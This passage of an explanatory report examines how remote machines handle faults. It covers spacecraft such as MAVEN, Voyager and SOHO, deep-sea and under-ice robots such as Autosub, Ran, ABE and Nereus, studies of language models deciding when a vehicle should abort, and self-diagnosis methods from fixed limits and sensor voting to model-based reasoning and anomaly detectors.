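Controllers kept sending commands, and NASA tried unsuccessfully to photograph MAVEN with a camera on the Curiosity rover. Solar conjunction then stopped all contact with Mars from 29 December to 16 January. NASA announced the end of the mission on 3 June 2026, after a review board concluded that the spacecraft was unrecoverable (Williams, 2026, *NASA Bids Farewell to MAVEN Mars Mission in Public Teleconference*).

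When MAVEN disappeared, signals took about 20 minutes each way. The trouble apparently began while the spacecraft was behind Mars and couldn't report it. By the time controllers could have known, they had no working link for sending a command to stop the spin. The delay probably didn't cause the loss, since a shorter one would have helped only if MAVEN had been able to receive a command.

Distance did make the link harder to restore. A transmitter near Mars might have reached the spinning orbiter through almost any antenna, pointed in almost any direction, while one on Earth has much less chance. Even a very powerful transmitter cannot reach a receiver that has no electricity.

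### One light-day away

Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, as NASA had predicted. Controllers confirmed this the next day, when they received a signal that had taken 24 hours to arrive (Dunn, 2026, *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away*).

Since 14 November, Voyager 1 had been sending only its carrier signal, without data, so the team used that signal and calculations of the flight path to confirm the spacecraft's distance. The project manager, Suzanne Dodd, was confident that the data would return but warned that "we can't do anything fast" (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). NASA was still diagnosing the problem on 27 November (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*).

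A month earlier, the Deep Space Network had found no signal from Voyager 1 during sessions on 18 and 19 October. The signal returned on 20 October, before anyone had sent a command to deal with the problem, according to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). Engineers have found that one group of thrusters went offline and the backups switched on automatically, but they are still investigating why contact was lost.

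Even the fastest human response would have been no quicker. A command sent as soon as the first session found nothing would have reached Voyager 1 on 19 October. The spacecraft was already transmitting to Earth again at about that time, because the signal that arrived on 20 October had left it on 19 October.

### Repairing Voyager 1's memory

People have nevertheless repaired Voyager 1 from almost as far away. On 14 November 2023, its science and engineering data became unreadable. The spacecraft still received and carried out commands, but its transmitter kept sending the same pattern of ones and zeros. Engineers traced the problem to the flight data subsystem, the one of its three onboard computers that packages measurements and health data for transmission.

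Engineers tried restarting Voyager 1's computer in December, but this didn't help. NASA warned in *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* that developing a new plan could take several weeks. Engineers often had to consult documents written decades earlier by people who had not foreseen such faults, so they needed time to work out what a new command would do.

On 1 March 2024, the team sent a command they called a "poke". It prompted the computer to try different parts of its software, in case it could get around a damaged section. The reply came on 3 March in an unfamiliar format. An engineer with the Deep Space Network decoded it, and by 10 March the team knew it was a copy of the computer's entire memory (NASA, 2024).

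The team could then compare this copy with one from before the fault. A single failed chip had corrupted about 3% of the memory. The engineers could not repair the chip, so they decided to move its software to other parts of the memory. No free space was large enough to hold all of it, so they split the code into sections, adjusted the sections to work together from their new locations, and corrected every reference to the old locations, according to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024).

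Engineers started with the code that packages Voyager 1's engineering data and sent it on 18 April. Two days later they could read the spacecraft's health data for the first time in five months. They took a second step on 19 May, and by 13 June all four working instruments were returning science data, according to JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024).

Signal delay accounts for little of the 158 days it took to restore the engineering data. The restart, the poke and the first move of code each needed a 45-hour round trip, less than six days in total. The team surely sent other commands too, but even 20 round trips would have taken less than a quarter of the time. The team spent most of the rest understanding an old computer and making sure the repair would not damage it further.

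The repair succeeded because the rest of the spacecraft still had power, stayed pointed at Earth, and could receive new software. The chip may have failed in an instant, but the failure did not spread, so it mattered little whether the repair took a week or five months. The delay did, however, mean losing most of the measurements that Voyager 1 would have sent in the meantime.

### When a command causes the trouble

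On 21 July 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a planned series of commands that contained an error. The spacecraft turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth and lost contact. It was 19.9 billion km away, so the centre of its radio beam missed Earth by about 700 million km, more than four times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

Voyager 2 was otherwise healthy and was already programmed to reset its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, so if the controllers had done nothing, they could have expected to lose contact for 86 days.

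On 1 August, the Deep Space Network detected a faint carrier signal, which showed that Voyager 2 was still transmitting. Rather than wait, controllers used the Canberra dish to send a high-power command telling the spacecraft to turn its antenna back toward Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and it took another 18.5 hours for controllers to find out whether it had worked. Data began arriving again on 4 August. FOX Weather's *NASA's Voyager 1 spacecraft makes yet another comeback after technical hiccup* puts the loss of contact at two weeks.

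The command could get through partly because Voyager 2 receives commands at a lower frequency than the one it normally uses to send data, and a dish of a given size has a wider beam at a lower frequency. With its antenna pointing 2 degrees off target, the spacecraft was therefore better able to receive commands than to send data to Earth.

Controllers caused this fault and corrected it about ten weeks before the scheduled reset would have. To do so, they needed the right antenna to be available. If they had made the same mistake during the Canberra upgrade two years later, they might have had to wait for one of the short breaks in the work, or for Voyager 2 to reset itself.

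In October 2024, engineers sent Voyager 1 a command to switch on a heater, expecting the spacecraft to have enough power for it. Its fault protection responded by switching off the main transmitter, according to The Debrief's *Voyager 1 Is Back Online Again*. Engineers found the spacecraft transmitting on a weaker radio that it had not used since 1981, and restored the main one in November.

A long delay makes errors like these hard to take back. A correction sent one minute after a mistaken command will arrive one minute after it, however far away the spacecraft is. But a controller near the spacecraft would see a bad result almost at once, while Voyager 2's controllers could see nothing for 37 hours. Scheduling each command for a set time helps, because controllers can cancel a stored command if they spot the error early enough.

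This is also why engineers cannot always save time by testing less. Suppose a fault will destroy a spacecraft in six hours, and a signal takes 40 minutes to make the round trip. Skipping a two-hour test might be sensible if the fix would otherwise arrive too late. For a fault like Voyager 1's failed chip, saving two hours would have gained almost nothing, and a bad command might have ended the mission.

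### Which faults can people repair from Earth?

Controllers can sometimes regain contact with a lost spacecraft, as they did with SOHO. This European and American solar observatory is about 1.5 million km from Earth, close enough that signals take only 5 seconds to arrive. In June 1998, mistakes by its controllers helped send it into a spin. Its solar panels turned edge-on to the Sun, it lost power and contact, and its fuel froze.

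As SOHO travelled around the Sun, sunlight gradually reached its panels again. Radio telescopes located it by radar in July, and controllers picked up its carrier signal in early August. They charged the batteries, thawed the fuel and pointed the spacecraft at the Sun again in mid-September.

| Spacecraft | One-way delay | What failed, and how fast | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVEN, 2025 | about 20 min | Began spinning, apparently during one pass behind Mars | Controllers, without a working link | Lost; NASA ended the mission after six months |
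| SOHO, 1998 | 5 s | Spun and lost power within hours | Controllers, once sunlight had restored some power | Pointing at the Sun again after nearly three months |
| Voyager 2, 2023 | 18.5 h | Antenna turned away as soon as a wrong command took effect | Controllers, with an automatic reset due later | Contact restored in two weeks |
| Voyager 1, 2023–24 | 22.5 h | Memory chip failed, with no further damage | Controllers, by moving software | Health data back in five months, all science data in seven |

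Power and the ability to receive commands mattered more to these outcomes than the length of the delay. Both Voyagers had kept them, SOHO recovered them by luck, and MAVEN apparently never recovered them. Voyager 1 was nearly 70 times as far away as MAVEN, yet its controllers repaired it. SOHO's controllers lost contact despite a delay of only seconds.

Four cases are too few to give a success rate, and the Voyagers are unusually durable, but the cases support a fairly firm conclusion about what distance prevents. Controllers can work on a fault for months if the spacecraft stays powered and in contact, even when every command takes a day to arrive. They cannot stop a fault that does its damage within the round-trip delay, and they have little chance against one that breaks the link. So a distant spacecraft has to deal by itself with a failing landing engine, and with a spin before its batteries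 run down.

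## Why can a ship's crew rarely take control of a robot in the deep sea?

A ship's crew can rarely take control of a robot in the deep sea because the acoustic link carries very little data, echoes garble the signal, and contact often fails completely. The delay itself is short, at about 5.3 seconds for a round trip by sound to a robot 4 km below its support ship.

### What replaces radio

Radio waves at the frequencies people use for communication penetrate only a few centimetres into the sea, according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026). This rules out both radio control and satellite navigation. A submerged vehicle instead estimates its position from its heading and its speed over the seabed, and the errors add up. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) reports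 that Autosub3, a British research vehicle, finished one 32 km mission about 740 m from its intended end point after its GPS antenna had flooded on an earlier mission.

Sound is the only wireless signal that travels more than about 100 m under water. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) describes a trade-off between its range and data rate. Low frequencies can travel tens of kilometres or more but carry only tens to hundreds of bits per second. Medium frequencies carry kilobits per second over a few kilometres, and high frequencies carry hundreds of kilobits per second over a few hundred metres.

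Light carries data far faster over short distances. Experimenters have used lasers to send 10 gigabits per second through 28 to 38 m of coastal water, and *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) gives a rate of over 1 gigabit per second at 100 m in the best conditions. But each metre of water removes the same fraction of the remaining light. If 30 m of water removes 90% of the light, 90 m removes 99.9%.

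### Sending a picture by sound

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) developed an acoustic modem that sends 80 to 5,000 bits per second or more, depending on distance and conditions, according to *Multi-Band Acoustic Modem* (2014). Some commercial modems reach 62,500 bits per second, according to *Above and Below* (2026). The table shows how long a message takes to send at each rate, excluding the signal's travel time.

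| Link | Data rate | 100-bit command | One-megabyte image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHOI modem, slowest setting | 80 bit/s | 1.25 s | 28 hours |
| WHOI modem, fast setting | 5,000 bit/s | 0.02 s | 27 minutes |
| Fast commercial modem | 62,500 bit/s | 0.002 s | 2 minutes |
| Laser over about 30 m | 10 Gbit/s | almost nothing | under 0.001 s |

Suppose a vehicle 4 km down, moving at 1.5 m/s, detects a rock face 30 m ahead, which it will hit in 20 seconds. Signals take 5.3 seconds to travel up to the ship and back, and the operator's reaction and the vehicle's turn might take another 5. That leaves about 10 seconds to send a picture, enough for only about 6 kilobytes at 5,000 bits per second. The operator would have time to override the vehicle, but would have to decide from a small, low-detail image.

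Echoes make even 5,000 bits per second hard to achieve. In shallow water, sound bounces off the surface and the seabed, and the echoes of one pulse can keep arriving for more than 100 milliseconds. At that rate, the modem sends another 500 bits in that time, so the receiver has to separate each bit from the echoes of hundreds of earlier ones. Echoes interfere less with a link straight up to a ship than with a long horizontal one.

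Movement also distorts the signal, as *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) explains. A vehicle approaching the ship at 1.5 m/s raises the pitch of its signal by 0.1%, about 200,000 times the percentage shift it would cause in a radio signal. If a message arrives damaged, asking for it again takes the crew another 5.3 seconds.

### Cabled and free-swimming vehicles

A cable avoids these problems. Light crosses 4 km of optical fibre in 20 microseconds, so the pilot of a cabled vehicle, called a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), can watch live video and steer by hand. The cable usually supplies power too, which lets the vehicle work for long periods.

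The main disadvantage of the cable is that it ties the vehicle to the ship. In drifting ice, the ship has to move with the ice, and a conventional ROV can work only within about 500 m of the ship, according to slides published by UNOLS, which coordinates American academic research ships. Ice can also damage the cable, and a typical ROV cannot return to the ship if the cable breaks.

A free-swimming vehicle, or autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), carries its own batteries and follows a stored plan. One AUV, Autosub3, covered 302.5 km in a single mission. The ship can leave to do other work, but the crew has no live video and cannot steer the vehicle by hand. They can exchange only short messages with it, and only while it is within acoustic range. James Bellingham told the National Academy of Engineering forum that vehicles without a cable must be autonomous.

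Some vehicles combine the two designs. They carry their own batteries and trail a thin optical fibre, so a pilot can control them live from as far as 20 km away. If the fibre breaks, the vehicle can continue as a free-swimming one and communicate with the ship by sound. WHOI built one such hybrid, Nereus, to reach the deepest parts of the ocean. According to WHOI's *FAQ* (2014), engineers also controlled it without a cable in 2012, through an optical modem.

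### What an acoustic abort can do

The most useful command a crew can send to a free-swimming vehicle is often "abort", which tells it to end its mission and surface, usually by dropping a weight. This command does not let the crew steer, but it is short enough to get through a poor link, and they can decide to send it without seeing a picture from the vehicle.

An acoustic command can work well against a slow fault. In May 2006, Autosub3 went into homing mode just before a dive and headed north. Because of a configuration error, it would have kept going indefinitely. The crew stopped it by acoustic command, but first they had to catch up with it. Griffiths and Trembanis call it fortunate that the ship could steam at 9 knots, since it could have managed only 6 while towing its usual acoustic equipment.

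The link can also fail. Two months later, Autosub3's acoustic unit sent no replies during three consecutive missions totalling 610 km. The vehicle came back each time, but the crew could neither track it nor check whether it was receiving commands.

Crews can also mistakenly override a vehicle that is working properly. On another mission, operators stopped Autosub3 early because they thought it was missing its waypoints. It was following its plan, but a couple of the waypoints were in the wrong places.

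### How a vehicle rescues itself

A free-swimming vehicle must also be able to abort a mission on its own, because an abort command may never arrive. Its software checks for signs of trouble such as a leak, a low battery, excessive depth or a computer that has stopped responding. Autosub3 once aborted at 50 m because it had started diving without an instruction about what depth to hold. It aborted another mission after two parts of its control network had been out of contact with each other for 403 seconds.

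A mission timer covers faults that these checks miss. If the vehicle is still under water after a set time, it ends its mission and surfaces. The timer works best with its own battery and release mechanism, so that it still works if the main computer fails.

A vehicle needs very little machinery to surface. Designers often make it slightly buoyant, so that it floats up if its motor stops, and add a weight that it can drop to rise faster. Some vehicles hold the weight with an electromagnet, which releases it if the power fails. Others use a burn wire, which corrodes and breaks in salt water when a current flows through it. At 1 m/s, a vehicle takes 67 minutes to rise from 4 km.

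At the surface, the vehicle gets a GPS fix and reports its position by satellite, and may flash a light to help the crew find it. Even if these measures fail, the vehicle may survive. One small survey vehicle was found essentially intact after ten months.

Dropping a weight does not always bring a vehicle to the surface. During a trial of Autosub2, the predecessor of Autosub3, a faulty altimeter let the vehicle plough through soft seabed sediment. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, its nose collected so much mud that the vehicle was too heavy to surface even after dropping its abort weight. The crew could see from acoustic tracking that it had stopped, but they had no command that could make it light enough to rise.

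### Why surfacing fails under ice

Most underwater vehicles can float to the surface after a fault, a minimal risk condition much like a driverless car pulling over. Under ice, floating up can trap the vehicle, so even a minor fault can lead to its loss. Sea ice is often thin enough for an icebreaker to reach a stranded vehicle, but an ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, is typically about 180 m thick at its seaward edge, too thick for any ship to break through.

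Griffiths and Trembanis illustrate the difference with a software bug that struck an early Autosub in the North Sea in 1999. Seven hours after launch, the vehicle got stuck going round an oval of 125 by 75 m. The crew found it easily by listening for its acoustic beacon. As an example of expert judgement, the paper estimates how likely the same bug would be to cause a loss elsewhere:

| Environment | Chance of losing the vehicle |
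|---|---|
| Open water | 0.1% |
| Coastal water | 0.3% |
| Under sea ice | 10% |
| Under an ice shelf | 70% |

The 70% would have been close to 100%, but some missions would end before the bug had time to appear.

A command to drop its weight could strand an under-ice vehicle against the ice. When it detects a fault, the vehicle therefore needs to turn round and swim out, which takes working propulsion, enough battery and a good estimate of its position. The crew could command it to return, but it may be 15 km away horizontally. Sound takes 10 seconds to travel that far and may bounce repeatedly off the ice and the seabed on the way.

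### Two vehicles lost under ice

The National Oceanography Centre lost Autosub2 on 16 February 2005, during its second mission under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. The vehicle was about 15 km from the open sea, beneath 250 m of ice. MarineLink reports that the crew heard its emergency beacon, which indicated that the vehicle had aborted its mission. According to the National Oceanography Centre, the beacon gave the crew its exact location, but they had no way to recover it.

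The inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under an Antarctic ice shelf could not establish the cause without the wreck. Its report, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006), concludes that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely explanations. If it was an abort, the vehicle may have been lost because it carried out an emergency response that would have saved it in open water. The inquiry put the chance that the original fault dated from manufacture or assembly at 52%, and from maintenance at 25%, though these figures are judgements. It sensibly recommended particular attention to electrical connectors.

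In early 2024, the University of Gothenburg lost a seven-metre vehicle called Ran under Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica. Ran had completed several dives there that January before it failed to appear at its programmed meeting point. Two years earlier, it had travelled over 1,000 km in 27 days under another Antarctic ice shelf, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*.

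While under 200 to 500 m of ice, Ran had no continuous contact with the ship, so nobody knows when or where it got into trouble. The ship turned back on its way home, and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, the expedition leader, Anna Wåhlin, compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack "without even knowing where the haystack is". A longer-range link might have told the crew what went wrong and perhaps let them send Ran another way out, although knowing their vehicle's location did not help Autosub2's crew.

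### Two vehicles lost to pressure

WHOI lost its Autonomous Benthic Explorer, or ABE, off Chile on 5 March 2010. ABE had just reached the seabed, 3,000 m down, at the start of its 222nd dive. It had dropped its descent weights and was checking its balance when the ship stopped receiving signals from both of its acoustic transponders.

ABE had several independent systems for returning to the surface, but it never came back. WHOI's *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (2010) says the team suspected that one of the glass spheres that kept the vehicle afloat had imploded. The shock would have shattered the other spheres and destroyed the systems for communicating and returning to the surface, so having several backups would not have helped.

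The loss of Nereus is the clearest evidence that a better link cannot save every robot. On 10 May 2014, local time, Nereus was at a depth of 9,990 m near New Zealand, and a crew was controlling it through its optical fibre. They had a pilot at the controls and five live camera feeds, but at 01:02 all five screens went black.

At first, the crew had little reason to panic. The screens had gone black at the end of each of the expedition's 14 dives, normally because the crew had cut the fibre on purpose so that Nereus could come up. They would then send it an acoustic signal to drop its weights. This time, the crew sent abort codes many times, and turned the ship and stopped its propellers to improve reception, but got no reply.

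Nereus had burn wires set to release weights 30 minutes after it lost contact with the ship, and again after 6 hours. The first delay gave the ship time to move out of the way, according to Marine Technology News' *Deep Sea UV Implodes in Kermadec Trench* (2014). The crew posted lookouts because they expected the vehicle to surface at 07:30 or, failing that, at 14:00. At about 13:45, they saw pieces of its internal structure floating past.

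*R.I.P. Nereus* (Pratt, 2014) reports that the debris pointed to an implosion, probably of one or more ceramic buoyancy spheres. A team member below deck had heard two loud sounds and then a series of pops at about the moment the screens went black, but nobody made the connection until the debris appeared. Sound takes nearly 7 seconds to rise from that depth, so the vehicle was destroyed before anyone on the ship could have heard it. The live video had also given the crew no warning they could act on.

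### How likely is a loss under ice?

Before sending Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, the National Oceanography Centre wanted an estimate of the risk. Operators had tried only two vehicles under ice shelves by then, and had lost both. That sample was too small for ordinary statistics, so *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis, 2008) used Autosub3's own record of faults instead.

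They gave ten specialists a list of 63 faults from 28 missions. For each fault, the specialists estimated the chance that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. The researchers averaged the answers and combined them with the distance each mission had covered. In simplified form, the chance of surviving a distance d is

$$S(d) = \prod_{d_i \le d}\left(1 - \frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)$$

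Here p_i is the specialists' estimate of the chance that a fault that appeared after a distance d_i would cause a loss, and n_i is the number of missions that went at least that far. If a fault with a 70% chance of causing a loss appeared at 34 km, and 20 missions had gone at least that far, the estimated chance of survival would fall by 3.5%. Medical researchers use a similar method, called Kaplan–Meier, to estimate how long patients survive.

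| Planned campaign | Estimated chance of losing Autosub3 |
|---|---|
| Minimum set of missions, no sea ice in front of the glacier | 10% |
| Minimum set, with 30 km of sea ice | 17% |
| Full set of missions, no sea ice | 20% |
| Full set, with 30 km of sea ice | 23% |

The estimates assume that before every mission, the crew would run the vehicle for 28 to 48 km somewhere they could recover it. Many faults appear early, so this run could reveal them while the vehicle can still surface. The vehicle's owner accepted all four levels of risk. Autosub3 then completed six missions under the glacier (Marine Technology Reporter, 2009).

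That success is weak evidence of whether the estimates were right, since even with a 23% risk the vehicle would usually come back. The specialists also disagreed widely about sea ice. Still, asking ten people improved on earlier estimates, which had relied on one expert who worked closely with the Autosub team. Engineers can also use the method to decide which faults to fix first, which may be more useful than the overall percentage.

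The results apply only to Autosub3 and the missions planned for it. Other vehicles and environments can be far safer or more dangerous. By September 2005, operators of the Seaglider, a small AUV, had lost eight of the first ten built but only two of the next twelve. By contrast, Brito and colleagues believed that all of the 150 or so vehicles made by Hydroid had survived their work in open water, near coasts and under sea ice.

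### Getting more from a slow link

Researchers are finding ways to send less data. *Above and Below* describes a method that reduces sonar images to their main outlines so that robots can build a shared map. In three tests, the data averaged 0.95 to 3.38 kilobits per second, which would fit through the WHOI modem at 5 kilobits per second. An operator might be able to use such outlines to steer a robot around a large obstacle, but the study measured only how much data the robots would need to send.

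*Cross-Modal Semantic Successive Refinement for Generative Image Communication over Underwater Acoustic Channels* (2026) describes a system that sends a text description and a compact set of visual features, from which a generative model at the other end rebuilds the picture. The system gives the most important information the most protection against errors. In simulations that combined ordinary photographs with recordings of real underwater channels, this helped it recover images from noisy signals. However, a rebuilt picture could mislead a crew during an override, because the model might fill in plausible but false details, such as a clean propeller when a rope is wrapped round it.

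Resident vehicles are instead based at a docking station on the seabed. A cable links the dock to a platform or the shore, giving operators a fast connection while the vehicle is docked. An optical modem can extend that connection by a few tens of metres. Beyond that range, operators must communicate with the vehicle by sound again.

### Letting the vehicle decide

Other researchers want the vehicle to handle unexpected faults by itself. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) tested whether language models could decide when to abort. In 480 simulated trials, a weight inside the vehicle slid forward and pushed its nose down. The correct response was to continue if the shift was small enough that the vehicle could still control its depth, and otherwise to drop ballast and surface.

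| Model | Small shift: correctly continued | Large shift: correctly aborted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 67% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 40% | 87% |
| Nemotron Nano, 12 billion | 5% | 90% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 made the best decisions overall, but it runs in the cloud, so a vehicle without a fast link could not use it. It also missed most of the large shifts that happened during dives, when a nose-down angle looked normal. The other three models are small enough to run locally, but they aborted too readily, which would waste missions in open water. Always choosing to surface would be disastrous under an ice shelf.

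The local models also took about 45 to 250 seconds to answer, even on a powerful desktop graphics card. A vehicle stuck 30 degrees nose-down at 1.13 m/s would sink about 140 m in 250 seconds. Halba and colleagues therefore recommend that the vehicle's ordinary control software put it in a safe state while the model generates a plan.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, tested a similar idea in a lake. They removed a vehicle's lower rudder and gave it a route with turns too tight for it. When it strayed off course, a language model increased the turn radius from 4 m to 12 m and halved the speed. Separate software checked that the new route was physically possible, and the vehicle completed it.

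The lake trial shows that a language model can replan a vehicle's route to allow for a damaged rudder, at least once and in calm water. The trial did not test whether a vehicle could do this alone in the deep sea, because the model ran on a computer on the shore and communicated wirelessly with a vehicle no more than 30 cm below the surface.

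## How does a machine work out what has gone wrong with itself?

A machine beyond the reach of human help has to detect that something is wrong and then work out which part has failed. The second step, called self-diagnosis, is usually harder because many faults produce the same symptom. If a spacecraft tries to fire its engine but detects no acceleration, the cause might be a stuck valve, an empty tank, a broken wire or a faulty accelerometer, and each needs a different response.

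The simplest methods require only a safe range for each reading. Others require spare sensors, a model of how the machine works, or years of past data.

### Limits and watchdog timers

The most basic check compares each reading with fixed limits. If an engineer sets a battery's limits at 0°C and 40°C, for example, the software raises an alarm when the temperature goes outside that range. Many spacecraft monitoring systems still rely on limits like these, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026).

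A watchdog timer is a similar check on a computer. It counts down from, say, ten seconds, and working software keeps resetting it. If the software freezes, the timer reaches zero and restarts the computer. This works even for bugs nobody foresaw, because the timer restarts the computer whatever caused the freeze. The mission timers that bring underwater robots back to the surface work on the same principle. But a watchdog cannot detect software that produces wrong answers while still resetting the timer.

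Fixed limits also miss any fault that leaves a reading within its normal range. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a star sensor, which uses the stars in its view to work out where a satellite is pointing. If the sensor's output freezes at a plausible value, it never crosses a limit. The satellite's control system keeps trying to correct an error that never seems to shrink, so the thrusters keep firing and may wreck the satellite.

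### Comparing sensors

With a second star sensor, the computer could detect a fault as soon as the satellite turned, because the frozen sensor's reading would no longer match the other's. It still could not determine which sensor was wrong. With three sensors, it can use the two that agree and ignore the third.

Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is

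$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

Voting therefore cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. But suppose a single cause, such as a power surge or a design flaw, also has a 0.1% chance of affecting all three sensors at once. That risk is more than three times as large as the risk of separate failures, and adding a fourth identical sensor would not reduce it. Adding a different kind of sensor that is unlikely to fail in the same way helps more.

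### Comparing readings with predictions

Spare sensors add weight and use power, so engineers often check a sensor against a prediction instead. The gap between the measured value y and the predicted value ŷ is called the residual:

$$r = y - \hat{y}$$

In a healthy machine, the residual, which is the difference between a sensor's actual reading and the predicted one, stays close to zero apart from random noise. A satellite's gyroscopes measure how fast it is turning, so the computer can predict how the star sensor's reading should change. If the satellite turns at 0.05 degrees per second and the star sensor has frozen, the residual grows to half a degree in ten seconds.

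Engineers have to decide how large a residual should trigger an alarm. If they set the threshold at three standard deviations of bell-curve noise, 0.27% of healthy readings will cross it, which means about ten false alarms an hour at one reading per second. Requiring three such readings in a row reduces this to about one false alarm in 14,000 hours, provided the noise in each reading is independent of the last. It also delays the alarm by two seconds, which hardly matters between planets but could matter during a landing.

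Several residuals together can point to the faulty part. If the star sensor disagrees with the gyroscopes, but the gyroscopes agree with a separate Sun sensor, the star sensor is probably at fault. A machine with hundreds of parts has too many such patterns for engineers to list by hand.

### Reasoning about components

NASA's Livingstone, a program developed at Ames Research Center in the 1990s, diagnoses faults using a model of the machine. Engineers describe how the components connect, how each one behaves when it is healthy or has failed, and how likely each failure is. The descriptions are mostly qualitative, so a pressure might be "normal" or "low" instead of a precise number. Livingstone then searches for the most probable combination of healthy and failed components that fits the commands and the sensor readings. It flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999 as part of the Remote Agent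 experiment.

Suppose fuel flows from a tank through an upstream valve, past a pressure sensor, and through a downstream valve to an engine. The pipe between the valves is empty at first. The computer commands both valves to open, but the engine produces no thrust. The pressure sensor reads normal.

If every part were working, there would be thrust, so at least one has failed. If other readings rule out the tank and the engine, at least one valve must be stuck closed, because a faulty pressure sensor could not stop the fuel by itself.

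If the upstream valve were stuck closed, no fuel would reach the sensor, and it would read low. It reads normal, so this explanation works only if the sensor is wrong too. If the downstream valve were stuck closed, fuel would fill the pipe up to that valve and the sensor would correctly read normal.

Let each valve have a 0.001 chance of being stuck and the sensor a 0.01 chance of being wrong. If the failures are independent, the chance of a combination is found by multiplying:

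| Explanation | Does it fit the readings? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has failed | No, there would be thrust | ruled out |
| Upstream valve stuck | No, pressure would be low | ruled out |
| Downstream valve stuck | Yes | 0.001 |
| Upstream valve stuck and sensor wrong | Yes | 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 |
| Both valves stuck and sensor wrong | Yes | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00000001 |

A stuck downstream valve is 100 times likelier than the next explanation, which gives it about 99% of the total probability. (The table leaves out the chance that the remaining parts are healthy, which is close to 1 and barely changes the result.)

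Three components that are each either healthy or failed have eight possible combinations, but 50 components have more than a thousand trillion. Livingstone avoids checking them all by looking for conflicts, which are sets of assumptions that cannot all be true. Here, "both valves are open" conflicts with the lack of thrust, so the program can discard every combination in which both valves are open, whatever the state of the other 48 components. It tries the remaining combinations starting with the most probable, so it usually finds a good explanation quickly.

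The diagnosis depends on what engineers put in the model. The valve example treats the lack of thrust as certain, but a real spacecraft might infer it from an accelerometer. If the accelerometer also had a 1% chance of being wrong, a false reading would be ten times more likely than a stuck valve. The computer would need a second sign, such as an engine that had stayed cold, before it could diagnose a stuck valve.

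NASA has since built much larger models. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a diagnostic system for the Orion crew capsule that runs on a laptop, covers about 3,500 possible failures and monitors about 2,500 readings once a second. NASA tested it with data from Orion's first test flight, from before launch until after splashdown, and with fault data the test team created. Operators could also ask which further failure would be most serious, according to ASU News. Flight controllers thought the system would help them understand failures faster if they had enough training, but Frank does not report how often its diagnoses were right.

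### Learning what normal looks like

A learned anomaly detector uses patterns from past data instead of the engineer's model. One common type is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to rebuild them. The autoencoder in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) compresses 64 consecutive time steps into 16 numbers. Because most of its training data is normal, it rebuilds normal patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large rebuilding error therefore suggests that something unusual is happening.

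This approach is called unsupervised because nobody has to label the faults in the training data. A supervised detector learns from examples that experts have labelled as normal or faulty. It can be better at recognising faults like those in its examples, but a new spacecraft has no fault history to learn from.

An anomaly alarm shows that some readings are unusual, but not why. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes how ground teams usually divide detection and diagnosis. Data analysts run the detectors and set the thresholds, then senior experts identify the fault by comparing the signals with past cases. A spacecraft that has to act alone needs to do both jobs.

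### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a spacecraft has one fault per 1,000 hours. Its detector catches 99% of faults, but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours without a fault. In 1,000 hours, it will raise an average of 0.99 real alarms and 0.01 × 999 = 9.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 9.99} \approx 0.09$$

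Only about 9% of the alarms are real. A detector that caught every fault would raise this share to just 9.1%, because most alarms sound during hours when nothing is wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% an hour would raise the share to about half.

On a seven-month journey to Mars, which is about 5,100 hours, the original detector would raise about 51 false alarms and 5 real ones. Engineers on Earth could easily check these, since they would average about two a week. But if the spacecraft stopped work at every alarm, most of its stops would be needless. If one of them interrupted the engine burn that puts it into orbit, the spacecraft could fly past Mars.

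A second, independent detector helps a great deal. If the spacecraft acts only when both detectors raise an alarm, about 91% of its responses will be to real faults, though it will miss 2% of faults instead of 1%. The improvement will be smaller if the two detectors rely on the same sensors, because they will often make the same mistakes.

### Results on real spacecraft data

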